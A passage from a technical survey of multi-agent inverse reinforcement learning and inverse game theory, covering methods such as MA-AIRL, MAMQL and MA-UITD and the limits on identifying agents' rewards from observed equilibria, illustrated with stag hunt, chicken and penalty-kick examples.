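| Total-value cooperation | 0.0015 | 0.104 | 0.061 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.085 | 0.409 |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | 0.0013 | 0.089 | 0.287 |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.104 | 0.271 |

The matching method does best every time, but the last row makes it less clear that knowing the solution concept is the reason. In that row the agents play a Nash equilibrium, so the Nash-only method makes a correct assumption, yet its error is as large as when the agents act as a team. Something other than the solution concept must explain that error. Lin and colleagues attribute their good results partly to strong prior information about the game. They do not report a cleaner experiment, which would apply each of the five methods to the agents of the other four, with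 the same prior throughout.

A simplified soccer game shows how much the prior can matter. The unknown rewards are each player's beliefs about its chance of scoring from each of 20 cells. Lin and colleagues assumed an adversarial equilibrium and inferred the rewards under several priors. They then had a player trained on the inferred rewards play 5,000 rounds against one with the true rewards. Under the vaguest prior, the trained player never scored and lost 32% of the rounds. The most informative prior specified that a shot's chance of scoring depends only on where the shooter stands. Under that prior, with the same observed play and constraints, the trained player won 25.3% of the rounds and lost 24.8%.

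The methods also depend on observing the agents' behaviour in every state. When Lin and colleagues replaced the observed behaviour in one of the first grid's 72 states with random moves, the error of the utilitarian Nash method rose from 0 to 0.052. With ten states replaced, the error reached 0.116, slightly higher than the Nash-only method's error with complete data.

### Noisy responses and adversarial training

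Exact equilibrium constraints do not allow for mistakes by the agents, and listing every state is impossible in large games. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) addressed both problems with a method called MA-AIRL. "Adversarial" refers to how the method trains its models, and the agents themselves may cooperate or compete.

The quantal response equilibrium allows for mistakes but gives no direct formula for the probability of a joint action, which a likelihood needs. Yu and colleagues proposed a different concept, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a game with one step, imagine that the agents take turns revising their choices. The agent whose turn it is sees the current actions $\mathbf a_{-i}$ of the others and picks action $a_i$ with probability

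$$P_i(a_i\mid \mathbf a_{-i})=\frac{\exp\big(\lambda\, r_i(a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\lambda\, r_i(a_i',\mathbf a_{-i})\big)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how closely it follows its reward. As the revisions go on, the frequencies of the joint actions settle down to a unique distribution, and that distribution is the equilibrium. For a game with many steps, the same construction starts at the last step and works backwards.

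This changes what the analyst assumes about coordination. At the quantal response equilibrium of the stag hunt with $\lambda=1$, each hunter independently chooses stag half the time, so they choose the same animal on half the days. Under the revision process, a hunter chooses stag with probability 73% when the other is hunting stag and 27% when the other is hunting hare. In the long run, both hunt stag on 37% of days, both hunt hare on 37%, and they differ on 27% (rounded). They match far more often than independent players would, without any signal or agreement, because each responds to what the other is currently doing.

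Even here the joint distribution rarely has a convenient formula. Yu and colleagues replace it with a pseudolikelihood, the product of each agent's probability given what the others did:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid \mathbf a_{-i},s).$$

They prove that with enough demonstrations, maximising this product gives the same rewards as maximising the true likelihood. In the hunting example, one hunter chooses stag on 73% of the days when the other does, so it values a shared stag more than a hare by $\ln(0.73/0.27)\approx 1$. The figure for days when the other takes hare is $-1$, the loss from hunting stag alone. Both figures are correct, but if an unrecorded common cause, such as the weather, produced the same frequencies, the analyst would wrongly infer that each hunter cares what the other chooses.

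For large games, MA-AIRL trains two models for each agent. A policy $q_i(a_i\mid s)$ tries to imitate the agent, while a discriminator tries to tell the demonstrations from the imitations. The discriminator has a special form,

$$D_i(s,\mathbf a)=\frac{\exp f_i(s,\mathbf a)}{\exp f_i(s,\mathbf a)+q_i(a_i\mid s)},$$

and its output is the estimated probability that the action came from the demonstrations. The policy learns by treating $f_i-\log q_i$ as its reward. When the imitation is so good that the discriminator can only guess, $D_i$ is one half everywhere and $\exp f_i$ must equal $q_i$. So $f_i$ still contains information about the agent at the end of training. In MA-GAIL, an earlier imitation method without this special form, the discriminator's output also tends to one half but then contains nothing from which to extract a reward.

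At that point $f_i$ mixes the reward with the agent's expectations about the future. To separate them, Yu and colleagues write $f_i$ as $g_i(s,a_i)+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s)$, where $g_i$ is the estimated reward and $h_i$ can absorb potential shaping.

"Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests its method, MA-AIRL, on simulated particles moving in a plane, with 200 demonstrations per task. When three agents had to cover three landmarks, the demonstrators' average return was −43.2. Agents trained with MA-AIRL reached −47.5 and those trained with MA-GAIL reached −52.8, compared with −391 for agents moving at random. In a competitive task, where one agent tries to reach a target and another tries to keep it away, the rewards inferred by MA-AIRL had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for MA-GAIL.

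In the cooperative tasks, the method found highly correlated rewards for the different agents, although its input did not specify that they were cooperating. This is a rare case of a fixed-concept method revealing something about how agents are related, namely that they want the same things. The correlation does not show whether they also choose their actions together, and the algorithm gives each agent its own policy that depends only on the state.

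MA-AIRL has to run its policies in the environment repeatedly during training. Neumeyer and colleagues avoided this for agents that move continuously, such as cars or pedestrians. They approximate the rewards by quadratic functions and the dynamics by linear ones near each recorded trajectory, which gives a game whose equilibrium they can calculate directly. Every agent in this game has its own reward and reacts to the others, whereas earlier work on such interactions often treated other road users as moving obstacles. The analyst must know the dynamics, and the approximation holds only near the recorded behaviour.

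### One agent at a time

Fu and colleagues showed in 2021 that an analyst who assumes Nash equilibrium can use single-agent methods. The analyst holds the other agents at their observed policies, solves a single-agent inverse problem for agent $i$, and repeats this for each of the $N$ agents. This avoids the heavy computation of finding equilibria and works even if the game has several.

Their guarantee depends on how well the single-agent method works. Suppose a policy trained on the inferred reward earns within $\varepsilon$ of what the observed policy earns, whichever reward in the chosen class is the true one. Then the observed behaviour is an approximate Nash equilibrium under the inferred rewards, in which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. In a normal-form game, if the observed agents were at an exact equilibrium, the newly trained agents are also together at an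 equilibrium of the true game, up to a gain of $2N\varepsilon$ from deviating.

In a Markov game the analyst also has to estimate the other agents' policies, and small errors accumulate over time. If each estimate is off by at most $c$ in every state and rewards are at most $r_{\max}$, the additional error is at most

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}Nc}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For two agents, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a 1% error in the policies allows a difference in return of up to 4 in the worst case, when the largest possible return is 10. On a version of the keep-away game, agents trained by the reduction came close to an equilibrium, since they could gain on average only 0.07 by deviating, compared with 0.01 for the demonstrators and 41 for random policies. But they did not quite reproduce the equilibrium in the recordings, as the agent trying to reach the target had a return of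 −6.5, well below the demonstrators' −3.8.

A more basic limitation appears in a version of chicken with two drivers. If one goes straight and the other swerves, they get 1 and −1. If both swerve they get 0, and if both go straight they crash and get −10. Fu and colleagues took as their demonstration the equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. The inferred rewards were these:

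| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Second driver | −0.233 | 0.267 |

The inferred payoffs reproduce the behaviour perfectly, but they turn the conflict into a game where both drivers get exactly what they want, a coordination equilibrium in the sense of Lin and colleagues. The method misses the conflict because it holds the other driver fixed, which gives it no information about how each driver's payoff would change if the other acted differently. If the first driver then faced an opponent who always swerves, it would keep swerving under the inferred payoffs, although under the true payoffs it should go straight and collect 1.

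Fu and colleagues ask for rewards that survive such a change. They call an estimate $\hat R_i$ player-agnostic if, for every possible behaviour $\pi_{-i}$ of the others, the best that agent $i$ can achieve is nearly the same as under its true reward:

$$\Big|\max_{\pi_i}\hat R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\max_{\pi_i}R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big|<\varepsilon .$$

One way to determine an agent's rewards is to observe the same agent with different partners. Another is to restrict the possible rewards until the observed behaviour determines them. This restriction was tried in a simulated first-price auction with four bidders, where the winner pays its own bid. One version of the method took the auction's rules as given and inferred only how much the bidder values the item on average. Another represented the bidder's payoffs with a neural network.

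Against the original rivals, the bidder earned an average of 0.252 with the inferred valuation and 0.223 with the network, compared with 0.257 with its true payoffs. Fu and colleagues then made the rivals value the item less, which raised what the bidder could earn with its true payoffs to 0.464. It still earned 0.458 with the inferred valuation, but only 0.366 with the network, about the same as a bidder who copied the old bids (0.386). The version that inferred a valuation was given the way one bidder's payoff depends on the others' bids, which is the kind of dependence the method got wrong in chicken.

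### Learning values directly

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) developed multi-agent marginal Q-learning (MAMQL) in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*. They were concerned that errors in the inferred objectives grow with the number of agents, because each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. Like the reduction by Fu and colleagues, MAMQL averages over the other agents. It learns a value $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$ for each of agent $i$'s own actions and assumes that the agent picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp \bar Q_i(s,a_i)$.

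This removes the contest between policy and discriminator. In the single-agent technique on which MAMQL builds, known as inverse soft Q-learning, a value function already implies both a policy and a reward. The multi-agent version of the implied reward, averaged over what the others do, is

$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\log\sum_{a_i'}\exp \bar Q_i(s',a_i')\Big].$$

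The method can therefore search over value functions and check directly how well they explain the demonstrations. The formula is Cao and colleagues' formula for a single noisy agent, applied once per agent, so each copy adds its own free function of the state. MAMQL works only with a finite set of actions, and Zhang and colleagues note that its training still uses new runs in the environment.

Zhang and colleagues designed MA-UITD (October 2026) for animals, whose recordings are fixed and whose world is hard to simulate. The method assumes that an agent's reward depends on the state it arrives in, through features $\Phi(s')$ shared by all agents and a weight vector $w_i$ for each agent. It learns how much of each feature an agent can expect in the future after each action, averaged over the other agents' behaviour. Multiplying these expectations by $w_i$ gives the value of the action.

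The method imposes two requirements. First, recorded actions should have higher values than alternatives sampled for comparison. Second, the expected future features after one step should equal the features just reached plus the discounted future features expected from the next step. Each pair of consecutive moments in a recording tests the second requirement, so the method needs no simulator.

In the animal experiment, two mice got a reward only when they went to the same zone. Zhang and colleagues allowed the inferred rewards to depend on the mice's positions and the distance between them. In five pairs, followers valued closeness more than leaders did ($p=0.026$). It is less clear whether followers like company, because staying close was useful even to a mouse that cared only about the reward, and the model had no separate term for that reward.

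### What an imitation score measures

Researchers usually test these methods with an imitation score, which compares the true return of the trained agents with that of the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues measured this score for MA-AIRL, MAMQL and MA-UITD on three simulated games, and also measured the correlation between inferred and true rewards at each step. In Simple Spread, two agents cooperate to cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, a "good" agent heads for a target while an adversary tries to push it away. In Gems, each of two agents can collect its own gem, worth 1, or join the other at a purple gem worth 6. Each cell gives the return, with the correlation in brackets.

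| | Demonstrators | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | −21.6 | −22.1 (0.64) | −28.1 (−0.14) | −21.8 (0.94) |
| Simple Push, adversary | 0.72 | −0.04 (0.18) | 0.47 (0.08) | 0.59 (0.56) |
| Simple Push, good agent | −7.23 | −7.89 (0.58) | −7.44 (0.00) | −7.32 (0.85) |
| Gems | 3.58 | 0.52 (0.23) | 2.59 (0.14) | 2.95 (0.71) |

MA-UITD scores highest throughout on both imitation and correlation with the true rewards. The two older methods, MAMQL and MA-AIRL, rank in opposite orders on these measures. For the good agent in Simple Push, MAMQL imitates better, but its rewards have no correlation with the true ones, while MA-AIRL's have a correlation of 0.58. The order also reverses for the adversary and in Gems.

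Rewards can explain the behaviour even when their correlation with the true rewards is low. For example, potential shaping with $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=-4$ can be added to the rewards of the agent that moves between places A and B. The rewards for staying in A, moving to B, staying in B and moving back were 0, 1, 1 and 0, and they become 0, −1, 3 and 4. The agent behaves exactly as before, but the correlation between the two sets of rewards is −0.24. MA-UITD assumes that reward depends only on the state reached, which excludes most shaping of this kind. Some of its advantage in the table may therefore come from an assumption that suits these games.

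An imitation score can still reveal a failure to coordinate. In Gems, half the demonstrations came from fully cooperative agents and half from fully competitive ones, so purple gems made up 50% of the gems collected in them. The share was 51% for agents trained with MAMQL, 45% with MA-UITD, and 0% with MA-AIRL. MA-AIRL's result is evidence of a failure, but the cause could as easily be the training as the solution concept.

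The successes are weaker evidence of how the demonstrators coordinated. MAMQL and MA-UITD both treat each agent as choosing separately, in response to what it expects from the other, but they reproduced the mix of behaviour even when half of it came from agents trained to cooperate fully. A good score shows that separate choices are enough to produce the behaviour, but the demonstrators may still have been acting as a team. A higher score is also not always better. In a version of Gems with continuous movement, agents trained with MA-UITD earned 3.98 while the demonstrators had earned 3.34, so the trained agents were behaving differently from the demonstrators.

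The same observed behaviour can sometimes be reproduced exactly under every assumption about how the agents coordinate. Suppose two hunters always hunt stag together. Under each of the five concepts of Lin and colleagues, an analyst can find rewards that reproduce this behaviour. But none of the five sets of constraints compares a hunter's reward for hunting stag with its reward for taking hare when its partner takes hare. If one hunter switches to hare, the prediction for the other therefore depends entirely on the analyst's prior.

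## What can be recovered when the form of coordination is known

Even when the analyst's assumption about coordination is correct and the record is long enough to show exactly how often each agent takes each action, many rewards fit the observed behaviour. The number that fit depends on the solution concept and on what else the analyst assumes about the rewards.

### One observed equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi extend the feasible reward set from one agent to several, so that it contains every combination of rewards that rationalises an observed Nash equilibrium. They illustrate it with a stag hunt in general form, where each cell gives the first hunter's payoff and then the second's:

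| | Second hunts stag | Second takes hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | A, A | C, B |
| First takes hare | B, C | D, D |

An analyst who sees both hunt stag every day can infer that neither would do better by switching to hare alone. That gives two inequalities, which involve only four of the eight payoffs. The other four can take any value. Freihaut and Ramponi give two games that fit, shown here next to the stag hunt used so far:

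| Outcome | Original | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only the first hunts stag | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Only the second hunts stag | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both take hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Equilibria without randomising | both stag; both hare | both stag | both stag; either one alone on stag |

In the first alternative, stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so the hunters no longer need to trust each other. In the second, the worst outcome is for both to hunt hare, and there is an equilibrium in which only one of them hunts stag.

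The difference matters once someone uses the inferred rewards. Two new agents trained on the second alternative might learn the equilibrium in which only the first hunts stag. In the original game, that hunter gets 0 and could get 1 by taking hare, while the other gets 1 and could get 2 by joining in. Freihaut and Ramponi measure such failures by the Nash imitation gap of the learned policies $\hat\pi$, the most that any agent could gain in the true game by deviating alone:

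$$\mathcal E(\hat\pi)=\max_i\,\max_{\pi_i}\Big[V_i^{(\pi_i,\hat\pi_{-i})}-V_i^{\hat\pi}\Big].$$

Here the gap is 1. Single-agent methods usually compare values instead, which works because all of an agent's optimal policies have the same value. This comparison may not work for games, since two equilibria of the same game can have different values.

The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of agents. When the agents do not randomise, the constraints on agent $i$'s reward in a given state cover only the joint actions in which everyone else follows the equilibrium. With $n$ agents and $k$ actions each, that is $k$ joint actions out of $k^n$. Two agents with ten actions leave 90 of each agent's 100 rewards in a state unconstrained, and three agents leave 990 of 1,000. (The general formula that Freihaut and Ramponi print for this set also restricts some of these free rewards, which their own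 stag hunt examples contradict.)

Freihaut and Ramponi consider a stricter definition, under which the rewards must rationalise every equilibrium of the true game. That definition would exclude both alternatives, because neither has an equilibrium in which both agents take hare. But the analyst would have to know about equilibria that the agents have never played. Freihaut and Ramponi also note that finding even one equilibrium of a general Markov game is computationally intractable.

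### Rewards averaged over the other agents

Agents that randomise reveal more about their utilities than agents that don't. At an exact Nash equilibrium, an agent that randomises between two actions must get the same average payoff from both. At a quantal response equilibrium, how often an agent takes each action shows how much better one action is than another.

Take a game with one step, in which the first agent chooses $a$ with probability $\mu(a)$ and the second chooses $b$ with probability $\nu(b)$. The first agent's choices follow

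$$\mu(a)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\beta\sum_b \nu(b)\,R(a,b)\Big).$$

Dividing the probabilities of two actions $a$ and $a'$ cancels the constant of proportionality, and taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_b \nu(b)\,\big[R(a,b)-R(a',b)\big]=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(a')} .$$

The analyst can observe everything on the right-hand side except $\beta$. On the left-hand side, the rewards appear only as an average over the other agent's actions. The analyst can therefore raise the reward for an action against one of those actions and lower it against another without changing the behaviour, as long as the average stays the same.

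In the original stag hunt, for example, one equilibrium has each hunter choosing stag half the time. Hunting stag then yields 2 in company or 0 alone with equal probability, for an average of 1, the same as hare. If the two stag payoffs are swapped, the average is still 1 and the hunters still choose stag half the time, so the same frequencies fit both a game in which stag hunters do better together and one in which they do better alone.

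In a Markov game, the result applies in each state, with the future added:

$$\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)R(s,a,b)=\frac1\beta\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)P(s'\mid s,a,b)V(s').$$

This is Cao and colleagues' single-agent formula, applied to the first agent's decision problem when the second agent's policy is fixed. The analyst now lacks both the long-run values $V$ and the way each average divides among the other agent's actions. With two agents and $k$ actions each, every state has $2k^2$ unknown rewards but only $2(k-1)$ independent observed frequencies, which is 200 unknowns and 18 frequencies when $k = 10$. Recording which actions occur together adds no information, because agents at this equilibrium choose independently.

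Extra assumptions can fill part of the gap, as a numerical example by Freihaut and Ramponi shows. The true payoffs are $A=3$, $D=1$ and $B=C=0$, and the analyst knows that the game has the symmetric form in the first table. The first hunter has $\beta=0.5$ and the second has $\beta=1$. (Freihaut and Ramponi define these numbers as temperatures, the inverse of $\beta$, but their results are correct only if they are values of $\beta$.) At equilibrium the first hunter chooses stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. The averages for the two hunters give

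$$0.89\,(A-B)-0.11\,(D-C)=2.58,$$
$$0.78\,(A-B)-0.22\,(D-C)=2.14 .$$

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives $A-B=3.02$, and then $D-C=0.98$. These match the true values of 3 and 1 up to rounding. The paper prints $B-A=3$, which is a sign error, since the first equation would then require $D-C$ to be about −48. The correct solution rules out both alternative games above.

The calculation works because the hunters differ in $\beta$. They therefore behave differently, and each one's average weights the partner's actions differently. If both had $\beta=1$, each would hunt stag 94% of the time and the two equations would be the same:

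$$0.94\,(A-B)-0.06\,(D-C)=2.76 .$$

The true differences of 3 and 1 satisfy this, but so do 2.87 and −1, which would make stag the better choice whatever the partner does.

Even when the analyst can recover both differences, those differences do not determine which outcomes the hunters prefer. Raising $C$ and $D$ by 9 leaves $D-C$ at 1 and doesn't affect behaviour, because it adds a bonus that depends only on the partner's choice. The hunters would then get 10 each if both took hare, and still 3 each if both hunted stag. So an analyst who knows the solution concept, both values of $\beta$ and the exact frequencies still cannot tell whether the hunters are better off when both take hare or when both hunt stag.

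### Several noisy equilibria

Freihaut and Ramponi turned to noisy play partly because they expected it to make the equilibrium unique, which would remove the ambiguity about which equilibrium the agents are playing. Their agents get a bonus for randomising, known as entropy regularisation, so they follow the logit rule.

For this they cite Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, who prove it for a narrower class of games. In these games, each agent plays two-player games with its neighbours in a network, and the agents' payoffs, multiplied by some fixed positive weights, sum to zero at every outcome. If every agent's choices are at least slightly noisy, such a game has exactly one quantal response equilibrium, and a common learning process converges to it. For arbitrary games, Leonardos and colleagues show only that such an equilibrium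 exists. The stag hunt is outside this class because both hunters gain from a shared stag, and no positive weights can make two gains sum to zero.

With little noise, the numerical example has several equilibria, just as the original stag hunt does. If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, stag pays $3p$ on average and hare pays $1-p$, so the advantage of stag is $4p-1$. When both hunters have a temperature of 0.2, or $\beta=5$, an equilibrium in which they behave alike must satisfy

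$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(4p-1)/0.2\big)} .$$

This equation has three solutions, near 0.008, 0.17 and 1. The hunters behave identically in every equilibrium, because each becomes more likely to hunt stag when the other does. As the temperature rises, the two lower solutions move towards each other until they merge and disappear at a temperature of about 0.28, leaving only the equilibrium near 1. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) finds this kind of merging, called a saddle-node bifurcation, in the stag hunt and similar games. Uniqueness therefore requires either enough noise or a special kind of game, such as a zero-sum one.

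An analyst can also ensure that the equilibrium is unique by searching only among games that have one equilibrium. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2022) gives conditions on the agents' costs that are sufficient for uniqueness, and notes that costs violating them can produce the same equilibrium. The search might therefore return a game with one equilibrium when the agents' actual game has several.

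When a game has several equilibria, pooling data from different groups can mislead an analyst. Suppose half the recorded pairs of hunters are at the lowest equilibrium and half at the highest. The pooled frequency of stag is about 50%, so an analyst would infer that $A-B$ and $D-C$ are about equal, when $A-B$ is three times $D-C$. The analyst could notice the problem, though, because the two hunters in a pair would nearly always make the same choice, whereas hunters at a single quantal response equilibrium choose independently.

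Having several equilibria helps if the analyst can separate the pairs by equilibrium. The pairs at 0.008 and those at 0.17 give averages with different weights, which provide two equations for the two differences.

### Restrictions that identify the rewards

Liao, Zhu and colleagues work out when limited data are enough to recover the payoffs in a two-player zero-sum game in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026). They assume that $\beta$ is known and that the first player's payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $Q(a,b)=\theta^\top\phi(a,b)$. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, the averaging formula gives $m+n-2$ linear equations in $\theta$. They prove that the data determine $\theta$ if and only if $d$ of these equations are independent. Otherwise, their method returns a set of weights that fit the data.

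A penalty kick shows how the condition works. A striker kicks left or right, and a goalkeeper dives left or right. The striker gains $\theta_1$ if they choose different sides, plus $\theta_2$ for kicking to the left, and the goalkeeper loses whatever the striker gains. If the striker goes left with probability $\mu$ and the goalkeeper with probability $\nu$, then

$$\theta_1(2\mu-1)=\tfrac1\beta\log\tfrac{\nu}{1-\nu},\qquad \theta_2-\theta_1(2\nu-1)=\tfrac1\beta\log\tfrac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

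With $\theta_1=2$, $\theta_2=1$ and $\beta=1$, the striker goes left 62.5% of the time and the goalkeeper 62.2%. The analyst can then recover $\theta_1$ from the first equation, using the goalkeeper's choices, and $\theta_2$ from the second. But if the striker has no favourite side ($\theta_2=0$), both players go left half the time. The first equation becomes $0=0$, and the analyst learns nothing about how much the striker cares about beating the goalkeeper. So whether the analyst can recover the weights depends on their true values as well as on the features.

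The method relies heavily on the zero-sum assumption, which lets the analyst learn about the striker's payoffs from the goalkeeper's behaviour. The assumption also rules out any common interest between the players. When each player has ten actions, the method can recover at most 18 weights, while the full table has 100 payoffs.

Freihaut and Ramponi obtain a stronger result without features. They assume a zero-sum game with linearly separable rewards, meaning that the reward is a sum of one term for each player's action:

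$$R(s,a,b)=f(s,a)+g(s,b).$$

In a one-step game, the first player's frequencies then give every difference in $f$ and the second player's give every difference in $g$. Together, these differences determine the whole payoff table up to an added constant. Freihaut and Ramponi show that for Markov games, the equations in each state again leave one additive constant undetermined, although they also contain the long-run values.

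Separability achieves this by removing most of the interaction. When $g$ depends only on the second player's action, it doesn't affect which action is best for the first player in a single step, though the players can still affect each other through later states. The stag hunt isn't separable, because in the numerical example a hunter who switches from hare to stag gains 3 if the partner hunts stag and loses 1 if the partner takes hare.

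More can also be recovered by observing agents that respond to each other's actual moves. *DIML* proves that if an agent makes a logit response to a known action of the others, its choices identify the payoff differences separately for each action. A hunter with $\beta=1$ and the payoffs of the numerical example would choose stag 95% of the time after seeing the partner go for stag, and 27% after seeing the partner go for hare. The log-odds, 3 and −1, are the two payoff differences that the average combines. The averaging therefore comes from agents choosing at the same time in a stable equilibrium, rather than from noise as such. *DIML* uses this in a method for agents that are still learning and adjusting to one another. The method must model how they learn, and its predictions were much worse when it was given the wrong learning parameters.

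Agents can also reveal more when they change partners, an approach that Villin and Dimitrakakis use in their work on altruism.

### How many observations are needed

The results so far assume that the analyst knows the agents' policies exactly. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) ask how many observations it takes to estimate the feasible set in a one-step, two-player game. Each player has $n$ actions and payoffs between −1 and 1. The players use fixed strategies that form a Nash equilibrium, and the analyst sees independent draws from these strategies.

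The estimate must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true set in Hausdorff distance, meaning that every game in either set has a counterpart in the other whose payoffs each differ from its own by at most $\varepsilon$.

For exact equilibria, no fixed number of observations is always enough to estimate the feasible set of utilities accurately. Suppose a hunter whose partner always hunts stag has also hunted stag on every recorded day. If the hunter always hunts stag, stag is at least as good as hare, and perhaps much better. If the hunter takes hare one day in a million, stag and hare must be exactly equally good, because an agent at an exact equilibrium randomises only when it is indifferent. The feasible sets in the two cases are far apart, but a record of ordinary length would look the same in both.

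Barbara and colleagues remove this problem by assuming that each player takes every action it uses with probability at least $\pi_{\min}$. To succeed with probability $1-\delta$, the analyst then needs a number of observations of the order

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\!\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)}+\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the number of observations needed to find out which actions the players use. For an action with probability 1%, it takes about 300 observations to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. The second term is the number needed to estimate how often they use each one. It grows with $n$ rather than with the $n^2$ entries of a payoff table, because the strategies alone determine the set.

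The alternative is to assume that the players are only approximately at equilibrium, so that neither could gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating. Rare actions then matter less, and the number of observations is of the order

$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,\alpha}$$

when $\varepsilon$ is small. A tenfold smaller tolerance requires ten times as many observations. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, no method can improve on either rate, and a very simple one achieves both. It counts how often each action occurs and returns every game in which those frequencies form an equilibrium. The result is a list of linear inequalities, to which an analyst can add other knowledge, for example that the game is symmetric.

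The rates hold for both zero-sum and general games, but they describe only how precisely the analyst knows the boundary of the set. More data does not shrink the true set, which always includes the game in which every payoff is zero.

Freihaut and Ramponi give bounds for Markov games, where the analyst must also learn how joint actions change the state. They assume a generative model, meaning that the analyst can try any joint action in any state and see what happens. For a pure Nash equilibrium, their method needs at most a number of samples of the order

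$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S|\prod_i|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A_i|$ the number of agent $i$'s actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the Nash imitation gap. The product is the number of joint actions, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about 12,000.

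For two agents at a quantal response equilibrium, the bound on the number of samples has an extra factor of $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any action. This factor is about 7,000 in the example where the hunters choose stag 78% and 89% of the time. At the highest equilibrium for a temperature of 0.2, each hunter chooses hare about three times in ten million, and the factor is about $10^{26}$. The bound is an upper limit, so the method may need far fewer samples. But noise helps identify rewards only if the agents make mistakes often enough for the analyst to count them.

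### When the noise is unknown

The results for noisy agents assume that the analyst knows $\beta$. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, try to infer $\beta$ along with the rewards in the zero-sum setting of Liao and colleagues. They use the temperature $\tau=1/\beta$ and assume it is the same for both players.

As with a single noisy agent, behaviour depends only on the ratio $\theta/\tau$, so careful players with little at stake look the same as careless players with a lot at stake. Virk and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the length of the weight vector, $\lVert\theta\rVert$, is known. Their method estimates $\theta/\tau$ by least squares and then rescales it to that length, which gives both $\theta$ and $\tau$. It works if the equations have full rank and at least one player does not choose uniformly at random. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ for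 $N$ observations.

They tested the method on random games with ten actions per player, five features, a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 observations. The true weight vector had length 1. The table compares the blind method with the standard method, which takes the temperature as given:

| Method | Temperature used | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | estimated | 0.124 |
| Standard | 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
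| Standard | 1 | 0.503 |
| Standard | 4 | 1.045 |

The large errors in the last two rows are almost entirely errors of scale. If the vector has length 1, assuming half the true temperature halves every weight and gives an error of 0.5, while assuming twice the true temperature doubles every weight and gives an error of 1. The blind method does slightly better than the standard method with the correct temperature, but it was given the true length of the vector.

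The method replaces an unknown temperature with an unknown length. If the assumed length is five times too large, the estimated temperature is too. The ratios between the weights are still correct, which is enough for many purposes. In the penalty kick, the analyst could still learn that the striker values the left side half as much as beating the goalkeeper. But if the two players had different unknown temperatures, the two equations would no longer determine even this ratio.

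The logit form is also an assumption. Without it, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour, as Haile and colleagues object. In this model, an agent adds a random error to the payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose stag is worth 1 more than hare, given what the partner does, and stag's error is uniform between −5.5 and 5.5. Suppose also that hare's error is 1.1 higher than stag's, unless that would put it above 5.5, in which case it is 9.9 lower than stag's. Both errors then have the same distribution and average zero. But hare's error is 1.1 higher 90% of the time, which is enough to outweigh stag's advantage of 1, so the agent picks the worse action 90% of the time. Similar constructions produce any other frequency.

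Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, accept that the theory has testable consequences only if the noise is restricted, and propose restricting the agents' responses directly. Agents must choose better actions more often than worse ones, and must choose an action more often when its payoff rises and the other payoffs stay the same. The first condition rules out the behaviour in the example above, but it is much weaker than the logit rule. If a hunter chooses stag 78% of the time, an analyst could infer only that stag is better on average, not by how much.

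Comparing behaviour across several games allows stronger tests if the noise has the same distribution in all of them. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) derives inequalities that the choice frequencies must then satisfy, whatever that distribution is, and applies them to laboratory data. Experimenters can run such tests because they set the payoffs, but in the inverse problem the payoffs are unknown. The assumption that the noise stays the same across games is also doubtful. Haile and colleagues cite experiments in which the best-fitting noise changed as players gained experience, and others that suggest it varies with the size of the payoffs. A value of $\beta$ measured in one game may therefore be wrong for the same agents in another.

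## Why the same behaviour fits several explanations

When both the utilities and the form of coordination are unknown, an analyst who changes the assumption about coordination can usually adjust the utilities to fit the same data, as with the two cooperating players in the prisoner's dilemma. The assumption and the utilities can therefore both be wrong and still fit. Economists who study industries met this problem early because they want to know whether firms collude but rarely see the firms' production costs.

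In economists' version of the problem, a firm's utility is its profit. The analyst sees prices and quantities and can estimate demand from them, but does not know marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Economists use the word "conduct" for how firms compete or coordinate.

### Two firms at one price

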